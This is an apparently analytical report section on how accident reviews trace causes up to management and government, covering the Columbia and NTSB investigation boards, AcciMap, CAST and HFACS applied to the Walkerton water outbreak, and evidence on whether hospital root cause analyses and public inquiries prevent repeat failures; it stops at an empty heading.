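When the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, NASA itself set up the investigation board and appointed a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, to lead it. According to Warwick, NASA clarified the board's charter before work began on 6 February, to avoid the criticism that its investigation of Challenger had attracted. Members of the House Science Committee still asked for a wider mandate and more independence in a letter published by SpaceNews (2003), and gave the Rogers Commission's charter as a model.

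NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, then changed the charter in stages:

- After a congressional hearing, he removed any requirement for Gehman to coordinate with NASA or await its approval, according to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews.
- He dropped the deadline and provided for the public release of the report, as *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003) records.
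- He gave the board final authority over the NASA staff who helped it and let it use people from outside, according to Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA*.
- In March, O'Keefe (2003) told Gehman that the officials leading NASA's support teams would be people who had not worked in the shuttle programme office during the flight or its final safety review.

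These changes improved the board's independence, its access to evidence and its freedom to publish. Its members widened the remit themselves, because they thought early on that the accident was probably not random and because members of Congress had urged them to examine the whole human spaceflight programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* says that they gave political, budgetary and organisational causes as much weight as the foam that struck the wing.

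The Columbia investigators' best reason for looking beyond the foam strike was that NASA had lost two shuttles to different technical faults under similar conditions. The agency had redesigned the booster seals after Challenger, and they did not cause the loss of Columbia. But the board found that by 2003 NASA had again become too relaxed about unexpected damage, its safety staff were again silent, and schedule pressure had returned. A review of the foam strike alone could not have explained the resemblance between the two accidents.

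The board traced some of these conditions to Washington. After the Cold War, NASA could no longer justify its projects as part of a race with the Soviet Union, and it could not obtain budget increases in the 1990s. The shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover overspending on the International Space Station. Uncertainty in the White House, Congress and NASA about when to replace the shuttle delayed safety upgrades.

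The schedule is easier to connect to the accident than the budget. NASA was under intense pressure to deliver Node 2, a section of the space station, by a fixed date. Grounding the fleet to solve the foam problem would have put that date at risk, which gave managers a reason to treat the foam as routine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline artificial, and its *Report Synopsis* attributed the pressure largely to a self-imposed requirement to complete the station. The board therefore faulted both politicians, for providing too little money (a level 5 cause), and NASA's leaders, for keeping plans they could not afford (a level 4 cause).

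### The transportation board's design

Congress had to negotiate the Columbia board's independence while the investigation was under way. For most transport accidents, American law settles the investigator's independence in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can open an inquiry without being commissioned and can subpoena evidence.

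Congress created the NTSB in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Investigators who criticised the FAA's rules were therefore criticising part of their own department. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the NTSB a separate agency. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members can still lose their posts before their terms end, as happened when President Trump removed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025.

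Investigators can name level 5 causes when they are separate from the regulator. In 1996, a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida and killed 110 people. The NTSB blamed a maintenance contractor for improperly packing oxygen generators and the airline for failing to supervise the contractor. It also blamed the regulator, the FAA, for not requiring smoke detectors and fire-suppression systems in that type of hold.

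The law also bars anyone from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. This protects the board's analysis and its conclusions about cause, so investigators can say that a decision probably contributed to a crash without also deciding who pays. Companies can still be sued, and lawyers can use many of the facts that investigators collect and can question witnesses themselves.

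The NTSB cannot make rules or order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But if it addresses one to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it and giving reasons for any refusal. The reply puts a level 5 decision on the record. Airlines and manufacturers that receive recommendations do not have to reply.

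Rosenzweig (2026) says in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the NTSB. But the board lacked the NTSB's subpoena power and statutory basis, and one department could dismiss all its members at once.

### Do outsiders know enough?

Insiders often object that outsiders do not understand the work. A congressional briefing paper, SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter*, noted that the Columbia board's original members were mostly military and few had significant experience with space programmes. NASA was open to adding members, and the board later gained Sheila Widnall, an aerospace engineer from MIT. Even so, its 13 members relied on about 400 NASA engineers.

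The NTSB similarly invites airlines, manufacturers and unions to help gather facts, because the people who built an aircraft know it best. These parties have an interest in the outcome, so the NTSB excludes them from the analysis and leaves independent investigators to decide what the facts mean.

Technical experts may also be poorly suited to finding strategic causes, since Cedergren and Petersen found that investigators tend to name causes from their own field. The Columbia board consulted specialists in how organisations manage dangerous technology, including Vaughan. These specialists could help the board understand why managers stopped worrying about foam, although they could not explain how foam damages a wing. The objection about expertise is therefore a weak reason to leave a review to insiders, and is better met by choosing reviewers with varied backgrounds.

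### Who carries out the remedies?

Outside reviewers also depend on others to carry out their recommendations. The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office by that name within weeks, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety work at the space centres still depended on other programmes for money (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003). Congress's auditors pointed out the problem in 1990, but it had not been fixed when Columbia was lost.

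This is a serious weakness, but it does not show that the commissioners misunderstood the cause. NASA's leaders could have given the office real authority, but chose a weaker version. The Columbia board expected the same resistance to its own recommendations. By Rasmussen's argument, the distance that leaves outsiders unable to carry out a remedy may help them see the cause, because they are less likely to stop looking once they find something one manager can fix. A later section covers how often anyone acts on their advice.

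### Independent but narrow

Independent reviewers are free to answer a question honestly, but someone else may have chosen the question. The cyber board's remit covered other cloud companies but not a separate intrusion at Microsoft, which the company disclosed in January 2024. A different group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into Microsoft's corporate email. The reviewers thought this suggested the same weaknesses, but they could not investigate whether the same decisions had allowed it.

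The board that investigated the Columbia disaster examined NASA's budgets, but the Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, did not. Independence alone does not explain the difference, since a president appointed the Rogers Commission, while NASA appointed the Columbia board and at first kept some control over it. The comparison is imperfect because the Columbia board worked for nearly seven months instead of four, could build on the Rogers report and Vaughan's research, and had a second disaster to explain. But its wider remit accounts directly for the budget findings, since the Rogers commissioners had decided that budgets were not theirs to review.

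A sponsor can appoint reviewers of unquestioned integrity and still get a shallow report if it asks them only about one night, one team or one machine. The Columbia board could widen its inquiry because Congress wanted a broad examination and NASA had given up its right to approve the work.

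## Methods that trace causes up to management and government

A wide remit allows reviewers to examine budgets and laws, but they still need a way to trace a broken machine back to a government decision. Safety researchers have designed methods for this. AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen published in 1997, is a diagram that sorts causes into layers from the work site to the government. CAST, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a procedure for working out why the people and organisations responsible for safety failed to keep control. Researchers have applied both to the contamination of a Canadian town's drinking water.

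### The outbreak at Walkerton

In May 2000, seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill from the water in Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800. The provincial government set up a public inquiry under Judge Dennis O'Connor, who heard 114 witnesses over nine months. O'Connor (2002) concluded in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* that heavy rain had carried bacteria from cattle manure into Well 5, a shallow well in cracked bedrock. The farmer had spread the manure properly. The town's water utility added less chlorine at the well than the province required, and it was not enough to kill the bacteria.

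Stan Koebel managed the utility, and his brother Frank was the foreman. Frank checked Well 5 on 13 and 14 May without measuring the chlorine left in the treated water, a test that would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Employees had skipped this test on most days for more than 20 years and invented the readings. On 17 May a private laboratory told Stan that samples contained *E. coli*. When health officials asked him about the water two days later, he said it was "okay", because he wanted to hide that he had been running another well without chlorine. The officials did not tell residents to boil their water until 21 May.

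O'Connor rejected the government's argument at the inquiry that Koebel or his utility was solely responsible. If the brothers had tested the chlorine every day, the outbreak would very likely have been much smaller, but it would still have happened. A continuous monitor with an alarm would have prevented it, and the province's environment ministry should have required one at Well 5. O'Connor found that the ministry's failure to do so had nothing to do with the brothers' misconduct, so an investigator could describe everything they did wrong and still miss it.

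### One chain of whys

In the five-whys procedure, which Toyota made popular, an investigator asks why something happened, then why that answer was true, and so on about five times. The Energy Institute used this kind of questioning in its pipe-cutting example. The same questioning can produce two quite different explanations when applied to O'Connor's findings.

| Question | Starting with the well | Starting with the warning |
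|---|---|---|
| Why did so many people fall ill? | Nobody noticed that the chlorine had failed | Officials did not tell people to boil water until 21 May |
| Why? | The operators did not test it | The officials had not seen the laboratory's results |
| Why? | They had long been inventing the readings | The laboratory sent its results only to the utility |
| Why? | They believed that even untreated water was safe | No law required it to tell anyone else |
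| Why? | Their training had not adequately covered water safety | The government had stopped testing towns' water in 1996 without making such a law |
| Remedy | Better training | A law on reporting |

Both chains are accurate. At each step the investigator must choose one answer to pursue, and nothing in the procedure favours one over another. If Rasmussen is right about why analysts stop, a manager at the utility would probably follow the first chain and stop at training.

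Neither chain leads to the missing monitor, the only safeguard in the case that would have prevented the outbreak. An investigator could find it by starting a third chain. Careful users of five whys follow several chains, but they then need a way to show how the chains connect.

### AcciMap

Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that many people prepare the way for a major accident while doing their normal jobs. Each tries to save money or effort, and none of them can see how their decisions combine. His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments and organisations had made decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, the number of passengers, the harbour and the timetable that all contributed to the accident. Overlapping safeguards can hide the danger because nothing visible happens when one fails, so people elsewhere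 do not learn that they are now relying on the next.

Rasmussen illustrated the AcciMap with a road accident in which a truck spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The analyst starts with the critical event, the loss of control of a dangerous cargo, and adds physical conditions such as snow and a narrow road. Next, the analyst looks for the decisions behind each condition, including the haulier's schedules, road maintenance, the rules on tank design and national transport policy. The analyst places each decision on the layer of whoever made it and draws arrows to show what influenced what.

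O'Connor's main findings fit the six layers of Rasmussen's map.

| Layer | Walkerton |
|---|---|
| Government policy and budgets | The Cabinet cut the environment ministry's budget, and the province stopped testing towns' water without requiring private laboratories to report bad results to health officials |
| Regulators | The ministry did not require a monitor at Well 5 or follow up its critical inspection of 1998 |
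| Local government | The utility's commissioners received the 1998 inspection report and accepted Koebel's word that he would fix the problems |
| Company management | Koebel let his staff skip tests and record false readings |
| Physical processes and people's actions | Bacteria overwhelmed the chlorine, nobody measured it, and Koebel hid the laboratory's results |
| Equipment and surroundings | The well was shallow, the rain was heavy, and there was manure nearby |

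The arrows matter as much as the layers. One runs from the Cabinet to the laboratory's failure to alert health officials. Another runs from the ministry to the missing monitor without passing through the Koebels. An empty layer also prompts the analyst to ask whether nobody at that level contributed or the investigation has not examined it.

On this report's scale, the level of a cause in the upper layers depends on whose failure is under review. If the review is of the utility's failure, the decisions of the ministry and the Cabinet are level 5 causes. If it is of the provincial government's failure, the Cabinet's acceptance of the risk is a level 4 cause and the ministry's inspection procedures are a level 3 cause.

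In a 2006 study, Vicente and Christoffersen tested Rasmussen's framework against the Walkerton outbreak, using evidence from the inquiry's 700-page report. They found that the framework's predictions closely matched the causes of the outbreak. Every level had contributed, some of the pressures went back 20 years, and most of those involved had little feedback to show them the danger.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because O'Connor's mandate required him to examine the effect of government policies, so his report already contained causes at every level. The point about feedback also fits the operators better than the Cabinet, since O'Connor found that ministers had received numerous warnings about the cuts. The study is good evidence that the framework can organise a complicated case, but it cannot show that an investigator who started with the framework would have found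 more than O'Connor did.

### STAMP and CAST

Leveson objects that Rasmussen's approach still relies on chains of events, with one chain on each level and links between them. Her own model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. In STAMP, a controller is anyone or anything that must enforce the limits on a hazardous activity, such as an operator, a regulator or a piece of software. A controller needs the power to act, feedback about what is happening and an accurate picture of what it controls. CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the procedure for applying the model to an accident. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* uses STAMP to analyse a friendly-fire accident.

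Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, worked through the Walkerton outbreak. They do not use the name CAST, but the steps are much the same:

1. They state the hazard and the limit that the system must enforce. People must not be exposed to contaminated water, so someone has to keep the water clean and someone has to warn the public if that fails.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who was responsible for enforcing the limit. Some lines carry instructions and others carry information back.
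3. They draw the structure again as it was at the time of the accident, and look for the reasons it had changed.
4. They examine each controller's inadequate decisions and the reasons for them.

The second diagram lacks many of the feedback lines in the first. Provincial laboratories sent bad results to the ministry and the local medical officer until the province stopped testing in 1996. Leveson and colleagues report that the province also dropped *E. coli* from its own water-monitoring programme that year and closed the programme the next year. Officials could still believe that the water was safe, partly because fewer people could tell them otherwise.

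For each controller, a CAST analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it believed, what it did and why that seemed sensible. The analyst can answer these questions for five controllers using evidence from O'Connor and from Leveson and colleagues.

| Controller | Responsible for | Believed | Did | Why it seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan Koebel | Treating and testing the water | Untreated water was safe | Let staff skip tests and invent readings | The habit was older than his appointment, and residents disliked the taste of chlorine |
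| The private laboratory | Testing samples | Results were confidential to the client | Told only the utility | It did not know of the ministry's guideline on reporting, and no law required it to do more |
| Ministry inspectors | Checking that the utility was safe | Well 5 was secure from surface water | Inspected three times without checking the well's history or thoroughly reviewing the daily records | Nobody had instructed them to do either |
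| Local health inspector | Responding to signs of bad water | The ministry would deal with the problems in the 1998 report | Filed the report | The ministry regulated the utility, and he had no written instructions |
| The Cabinet | Laws and budgets | The risks of the cuts were manageable | Approved the cuts without a risk assessment | It wanted to reduce spending and regulation |

Each row suggests a remedy that punishing the Koebels would not provide. A laboratory that thinks its results are confidential will keep withholding them until someone tells it otherwise. The health inspector's row shows a gap between two organisations, because he relied on the ministry and the ministry did not return.

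An analyst who asks the last question and insists on finding a sensible reason for everything may end up excusing dishonesty. Koebel's beliefs help to explain the skipped tests, but O'Connor found that they did not explain why he misled health officials when he knew people were falling ill. He misled them to protect himself.

CAST has an advantage over AcciMap when the cause is a failure to act. O'Connor describes all the ministry's failings as omissions. An AcciMap can include a box for a missing regulation, but the analyst has to think of it first. A CAST analyst starts by listing what each controller was supposed to do, which makes it easier to notice a duty that nobody performed.

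Leveson and colleagues also explain why the controls kept weakening. As monitoring declined, leaders knew less about the state of the water system. They thought it was in better condition than it was, so they dismissed warnings and removed more controls as red tape. This explanation is plausible, but the diagram shows only the direction of each influence, not its size.

### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a checklist based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation accidents. An analyst sorts the causes under four headings: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences such as budgets and management priorities.

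At Walkerton, Frank Koebel's failure to test the chlorine would be an unsafe act. His mistaken belief that the water was safe would be a condition behind it, and the commissioners' failure to follow up the 1998 report would probably count as unsafe supervision. The Cabinet has no obvious place, because the highest level covers only the organisation. Some later versions add a fifth level for outside influences such as regulators and governments.

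Standard headings make it easier to compare accidents. An air force that classifies 200 crashes under them can count how many involved poor supervision, which it could not easily do with 200 separate AcciMaps. But those totals will not include level 5 causes if no heading covers them. An analyst could get some of both benefits by drawing AcciMaps with a standard list of contributing factors.

### The same accident under different methods

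*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019) lists four methods that safety researchers have used widely since the turn of the century: AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP with CAST, and Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method. If analysts applied several of these methods to one accident and reached similar conclusions, we would have more reason to trust the results.

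Several studies have compared methods such as AcciMap and STAMP with older ones that treat an accident as a sequence of causes and effects. A comparison on one accident cannot establish which method is best. Analysts using the same method can also disagree, so measuring the effect of the method requires several people to use each one. Even agreement would not prove the analysts right, because ten people using a form with no place for the government might all leave it out.

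O'Connor, Vicente and Christoffersen, and Leveson's team all attributed the Walkerton outbreak to causes at several levels, from the operators to the provincial government. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because both research teams relied on O'Connor's report.

Leveson and colleagues also used a magazine article by a local farmer, and their account is wider in places, covering the growth of factory farming in the area and the lack of controls on land near wells. But O'Connor reports that when ministry officials discussed land controls with the town in 1978, they were mainly concerned with a different farm from the one that later contaminated the water. Controls on the farm they discussed would not have prevented the outbreak, though a general law on manure might have.

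The accounts also differ on the size of the cuts. Leveson and colleagues say that the ministry laid off 900 of its 2,400 monitoring and enforcement staff, while O'Connor puts the reduction at more than 750 employees. Neither method gives analysts a way to decide which source to believe.

O'Connor also concluded that the policies examined in the Walkerton Inquiry's *Other Government Policies, Practices, and Procedures*, on matters such as electricity law, municipal restructuring and provincial grants, had not affected the outbreak. An analyst could easily have put each of them on an AcciMap. The method encourages people to add causes, so they also need to remove those that the evidence does not support.

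CAST takes more work than the other methods. Rasmussen's map of the oil spill fits into a single figure, while Leveson and colleagues used two control diagrams, a model of how the system changed and an appendix on the individual controllers. They still left the federal government off their diagram and omitted decisions about the water system's original design to save space. They admit that modeling everything is usually impractical. Analysts using CAST therefore still have to choose where to stop, but readers can see from the diagram where they stopped.

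### Evidence that a method cannot supply

Ali (2004), in *A socio-ecological autopsy of the E. coli O157:H7 outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario*, observes that official health investigators tend to treat social and political conditions as outside their scope. Popular accounts often blame individuals or politicians and play down ecological causes. If an analyst had only a health investigation that established where the bacteria came from and when people drank the water, an AcciMap would show that the upper layers were empty, but the analyst would have nothing to put in them.

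Tracing the Cabinet's part in the outbreak depended heavily on access to documents. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Ministry of the Environment Budget Reductions* records that in February 1996 the Cabinet approved a plan that warned of increased risks to the environment and human health. In May the ministry published a modified version without these warnings, in which it promised to maintain the existing level of environmental protection.

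Ministers had information about the risks but approved the cuts without asking anyone to assess them, so requiring a risk assessment before such a decision would be a better remedy than giving ministers better information. A CAST analyst who had only the published plan would probably have concluded that ministers did not know about the risks and needed to be better informed. O'Connor could tell that they had been informed because he had the original plan and could question the premier. Leveson and colleagues credit his inquiry with making their analysis possible, and say that most accident reports do not go as deep.

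### How much a remote cause contributed

The Cabinet's cuts led to the outbreak in two ways, and the evidence is much stronger for the one involving laboratory reporting. The province stopped testing towns' water to save money but did not require private laboratories to report bad results to health officials. In 1997 the health minister asked for legislation, but the environment minister declined to propose any because a guideline already covered the matter. Walkerton's laboratory did not know about the guideline. O'Connor was satisfied that it would have obeyed a law, and that officials would then have told people to boil their water by 19 May.

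The laboratory could have reported the contamination even though no law required it to. Leveson and colleagues report that a different laboratory tested Walkerton's water in the first months of 2000 and told the ministry about contamination five times. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not inform the medical officer. This supports O'Connor's view that laboratories should have had to notify the medical officer directly.

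The weaker causal link is through inspections. The Walkerton Inquiry found that the ministry's local office inspected municipal water systems 16 times in 1994–95 and 10 times in 1999–2000. By then its officers had an average of 7.7 hours a year for each system. But the office had not lost many staff. O'Connor was not certain that anyone would have followed up the 1998 inspection without the cuts, and concluded only that the cuts made a follow-up less likely.

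Inspections before the cuts add to the doubt. In 1991, an inspector missed both the weakness of Well 5 and the utility's improper practices. More inspections of the same kind might have missed them again, so poor instructions may have mattered more than the number of visits.

An AcciMap does not show this difference in strength. Suppose the chance of a follow-up inspection was 60 per cent before the cuts and 30 per cent after, and that half of such inspections would have made the utility correct its practices. The cuts would then have raised the chance that the utility did not correct them from 70 to 85 per cent. The arrow would look the same for a rise from 70 to 71 per cent. With these figures, the cuts would also fail the ATSB's test for a contributing factor, because the chance of a follow-up without them, 60 per cent, is below the test's 66 per cent threshold.

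Even well-supported estimates can mislead when two of them count the same people. O'Connor calculated that 300 to 400 people would have escaped illness if Koebel had told the truth on 19 May. He gives the same figure for a law that would have required laboratories to report bad results, though he thought such a law would probably not have saved any lives. Either Koebel or the government could have prevented all of these same illnesses, so they can't sensibly be divided between the two.

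## Whether reviews prevent repeat failures

O'Connor could estimate how many people in Walkerton would have escaped illness if the law had made laboratories report bad results. Finding out whether a review has prevented a later failure is harder, because nobody can count accidents that did not happen. People can also disagree about what counts as a repeat. The loss of Columbia repeated the loss of Challenger at cause level 4, since NASA had again accepted a known danger, but not at level 1, since different parts failed.

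### Four steps to prevention

Four things have to happen before a review prevents a repeat failure:

1. The reviewers find a cause that could operate again.
2. They propose a remedy that acts on that cause.
3. Somebody carries out the remedy.
4. The rate of failure falls as a result.

A hospital can identify the causes of an error and still fail to address them. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The hospital's root cause analysis found that staff had brought two lenses into the operating room and that the double check had failed. The action plan included a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. None of these would have kept a second lens out of the room. A year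 later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose reviewers find an important cause in 70 per cent of cases and propose a remedy that acts on it in half of those. Managers then carry out 65 per cent of these remedies, and half of those succeed. Only about 11 per cent of reviews would prevent a repeat failure. If reviewers always found an important cause, the figure would rise to only 16 per cent.

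### Weak and strong remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple version of this ranking. The most effective remedy removes the hazard by design, the next best puts a physical guard in front of it, and the least effective warns people about it. Retraining, reminders and new written policies are among the weaker remedies because they have to work every time someone does the task, even when that person is tired.

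A drug error described in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost, 2008) shows the difference. A nurse setting up a pump to deliver painkillers into the epidural space, next to the spine, connected the tube to a vein by mistake, which could have killed the patient. The hospital's root cause analysis team identified flaws in the design of the epidural catheter but thought fixing them was beyond its scope, so it recommended re-educating the staff. Between 1999 and 2007, the organisation that sets American drug standards received 1,600 reports of the same kind of misconnection.

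More than 6,000 American hospitals used such pumps, and Wu and colleagues argue that changing the device would work better than trying to educate the staff at all of them. But a single hospital has little power over a manufacturer. The International Organization for Standardization eventually published a standard in 2016 for spinal and epidural connectors that do not fit intravenous ones, a level 5 remedy for a mistake that each hospital had been treating at level 1.

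The ranking is a sensible presumption, but researchers have not tested it thoroughly. It rests largely on engineering experience and the judgement of experts and front-line staff. Weak remedies, such as checklists, sometimes seem to work. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. But Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals. Staff in the eight hospitals may have used the checklist more seriously because they had joined a study of it. If so, the difference supports the ranking's main idea, that administrative remedies depend on the effort people put into them.

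A remedy's strength does not depend on the level of the cause. A connector that fits only the right tube is a strong remedy for a level 1 error. A hospital board's declaration after an accident that safety comes first is a weak remedy for a level 4 cause, such as the board's earlier decision to use a dangerous method to save money. In practice, strength and level often go together, because a ward manager can put up a poster but cannot redesign a connector. Reviewers who stop at causes within their own authority therefore often have only weak remedies to offer.

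### What hospitals recommend

Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 RCAs from a 750-bed American teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. New York State required an RCA after certain serious events. A team of six to eight people usually met once or twice and finished within 30 to 60 days.

Only 106 of the 302 analyses proposed any remedy. The most common proposals were training (20 per cent), process changes (19.6 per cent) and reminding staff of an existing policy (15.2 per cent). These percentages are safer as a rough guide than as exact values, because the paper reports 731 proposals in its abstract but 499 in its results. The second figure fits the reported average of 4.7 per analysis.

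One team investigated a case in which surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. It concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and attributed the event partly to human error. Its remedy was to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. A team analysed every case of this kind, but surgeons at the hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years. Medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body also recurred.

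Kellogg and colleagues suggest that these events recurred because the remedies were weak. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no comparison hospital that used stronger remedies. We also learn little from counting repeats at one hospital. This hospital performed 35,000 operations a year, so if surgeons leave an object behind in one operation in 7,000, there would be an average of five cases a year. A remedy that prevented a fifth of them would reduce the average to four, and it would take decades of records to distinguish that change from luck.

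### What hospitals carry out

Hospitals do not carry out all the remedies their reviewers propose. Wu and colleagues cite two studies of American veterans' hospitals. Staff had fully carried out 61.4 per cent of the actions in the study of suicidal behaviour and 68.1 per cent in the study of falls. In the suicide study, they had partly carried out another 20 per cent, and strong actions made up less than half of the total. Peerally and colleagues report estimates of the share carried out ranging from 45 to 70 per cent, and note that hospitals have few incentives to check. Staff may treat the report as the end of the job, especially if they have a deadline for producing it.

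A remedy can also create a new risk. If a hospital locks up a dangerous drug to prevent mix-ups, for example, a nurse may take longer to reach it in an emergency. Someone has to keep measuring the risk after the remedy is in place, but Wu and colleagues found that hospitals rarely did. In an RCA, investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it. Wu and colleagues wanted hospitals to also ask whether the risk had actually fallen. In 2008 the researchers found no peer-reviewed study of whether RCA reduced risk, even though veterans' hospitals alone had completed more than 7,000 analyses, each taking 20 to 90 hours of staff time.

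*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* goes further, concluding that current reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm. It points out that rates of harm have improved little in Australia, the United States or elsewhere. That evidence is discouraging but not conclusive, because hospitals now treat older and sicker patients with more complicated methods, and harm might have increased without the reviews. Hospitals may also have become better at recording harm.

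England's campaign against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, is the most promising counter-example. The government required hospitals to carry out a root cause analysis (RCA) of every MRSA bloodstream infection that a patient acquired in their care, and these infections fell by more than half in about four years. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* calls the requirement a cornerstone of the campaign. But hospitals also had a national target to halve infections and were improving hand-washing and the care of intravenous lines, so nobody can say how much the reviews contributed. Mater Dei Hospital in Malta tried to copy the English approach in 2010, but its clinical teams did not take responsibility for the analyses, which happened only after infection-control specialists took charge.

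### England's new framework

England has since tried to improve hospital reviews nationally through the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which the health service introduced in August 2022 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). It became compulsory in autumn 2023 for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services. Trusts no longer have to investigate every serious incident. They can concentrate on fewer cases and examine how tasks, equipment, management and outside pressures interact, instead of looking for a root cause.

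Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven investigation reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one mental health trust. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on several criteria. The average score rose from 1.14 to 2 for using a systems approach and from 1 to 1.86 for the quality of recommendations. The number of recommendations more than doubled, from 57 to about 135, and their most common focus shifted from tasks to the organisation.

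The remedies did not become stronger. Administrative measures such as training and written policies made up 82 per cent of recommendations before the change and 89 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of the shift towards the organisation came from policy updates, which the researchers counted as organisational measures and which rose from 5 to 18 per cent of recommendations. An investigator can therefore examine the trust's procedures instead of blaming a nurse and still recommend that staff follow a revised document.

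Seven earlier reports and seven later ones make a small sample, and the incidents differed. All the later reports concerned deaths or homicides, while the earlier ones included a medication error and a case of aggression. Challinor and colleagues also point out that strong remedies are harder to design in mental health care, where clinicians must judge risks that change with the patient.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety risks across English health care, reached similar conclusions in 2025. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* draws on interviews with HSSIB investigators and teachers, who reported that health staff welcomed the move away from blame and had learned the language of systems, but often applied the methods superficially. By July 2025, 21,952 staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course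 and 6,598 had finished it. For most who took it, the course was their only training in the methods. Some staff had attended PSIRF training in their own time because their employers would not release them.

Trusts have also begun to hold after-action reviews for many incidents they would once have investigated. This saves time and may help a team do its own work better. But a ward's staff, like an infantry platoon, are unlikely to re-examine a decision made far above them. HSSIB also warns that facilitators need proper training.

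Other evaluations have measured opinions of PSIRF or progress in adopting it. Health Innovation Network's *GP PSIRF Year 2 Formative Evaluation Report* (2026) drew on 36 survey responses and interviews or focus groups with 30 people, and found broad support among people involved in a trial of PSIRF in family doctors' practices. The Response Study, a publicly funded evaluation that began in 2022, surveyed every organisation adopting PSIRF in 2023 and again in 2025 about how they were putting it into practice. Widespread support makes staff more likely to cooperate with investigators, but it does not show whether patients suffer fewer repeat incidents.

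### Public inquiries and their recommendations

Public inquiries are better placed than hospital teams to find causes at levels 4 and 5, but they disband after they report. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, found in *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change* (2017) that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of 68 British inquiries since 1990 to see what the government had done. Ministers may have acted on the recommendations of many of the others, but nobody had systematically checked.

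A House of Lords committee concluded in *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024) that governments too often failed to carry out recommendations they had accepted. It proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor progress. In 2025 the government promised to keep a public record of new inquiry recommendations and its responses to them. The record would make it easier to spot accepted recommendations that had not been carried out, but it would not force the government to act on them.

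Delay can be fatal even when investigators have identified the right problem. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. After the inquests in 2013, the coroner asked the government to clarify its guidance on fire safety in buildings, particularly on how fire spreads over outside walls. Officials had not published revised guidance by June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) criticised the government department for its lack of urgency. Prompt revision might not have prevented the disaster, but it could have produced clearer guidance before the tower's owners fitted the cladding, which they had done by 2016.

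Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) that officials often produce "lessons learned" reports to prove that they have done something about a disaster, rather than to learn from it. Few people read these reports afterwards, and it may take another disaster to find out whether anyone learned from them. Peerally and colleagues describe something similar in hospitals, where a root cause analysis can become a ritual that leaves a memorial to the incident. Birkland's argument explains why an organisation might publish a long list of remedies and then lose interest. It does not help identify which reports are of this kind, since an honest report that a later government ignores would look much the same.

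Some inquiries lead to major changes. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the industry and government accepted them all. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that promoted oil production, and required operators to show a regulator that their platforms were safe. No platform disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since. However, Piper Alpha was the only one in more than twenty years of production before the inquiry, so the record since then is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes worked.

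### Commercial aviation's record

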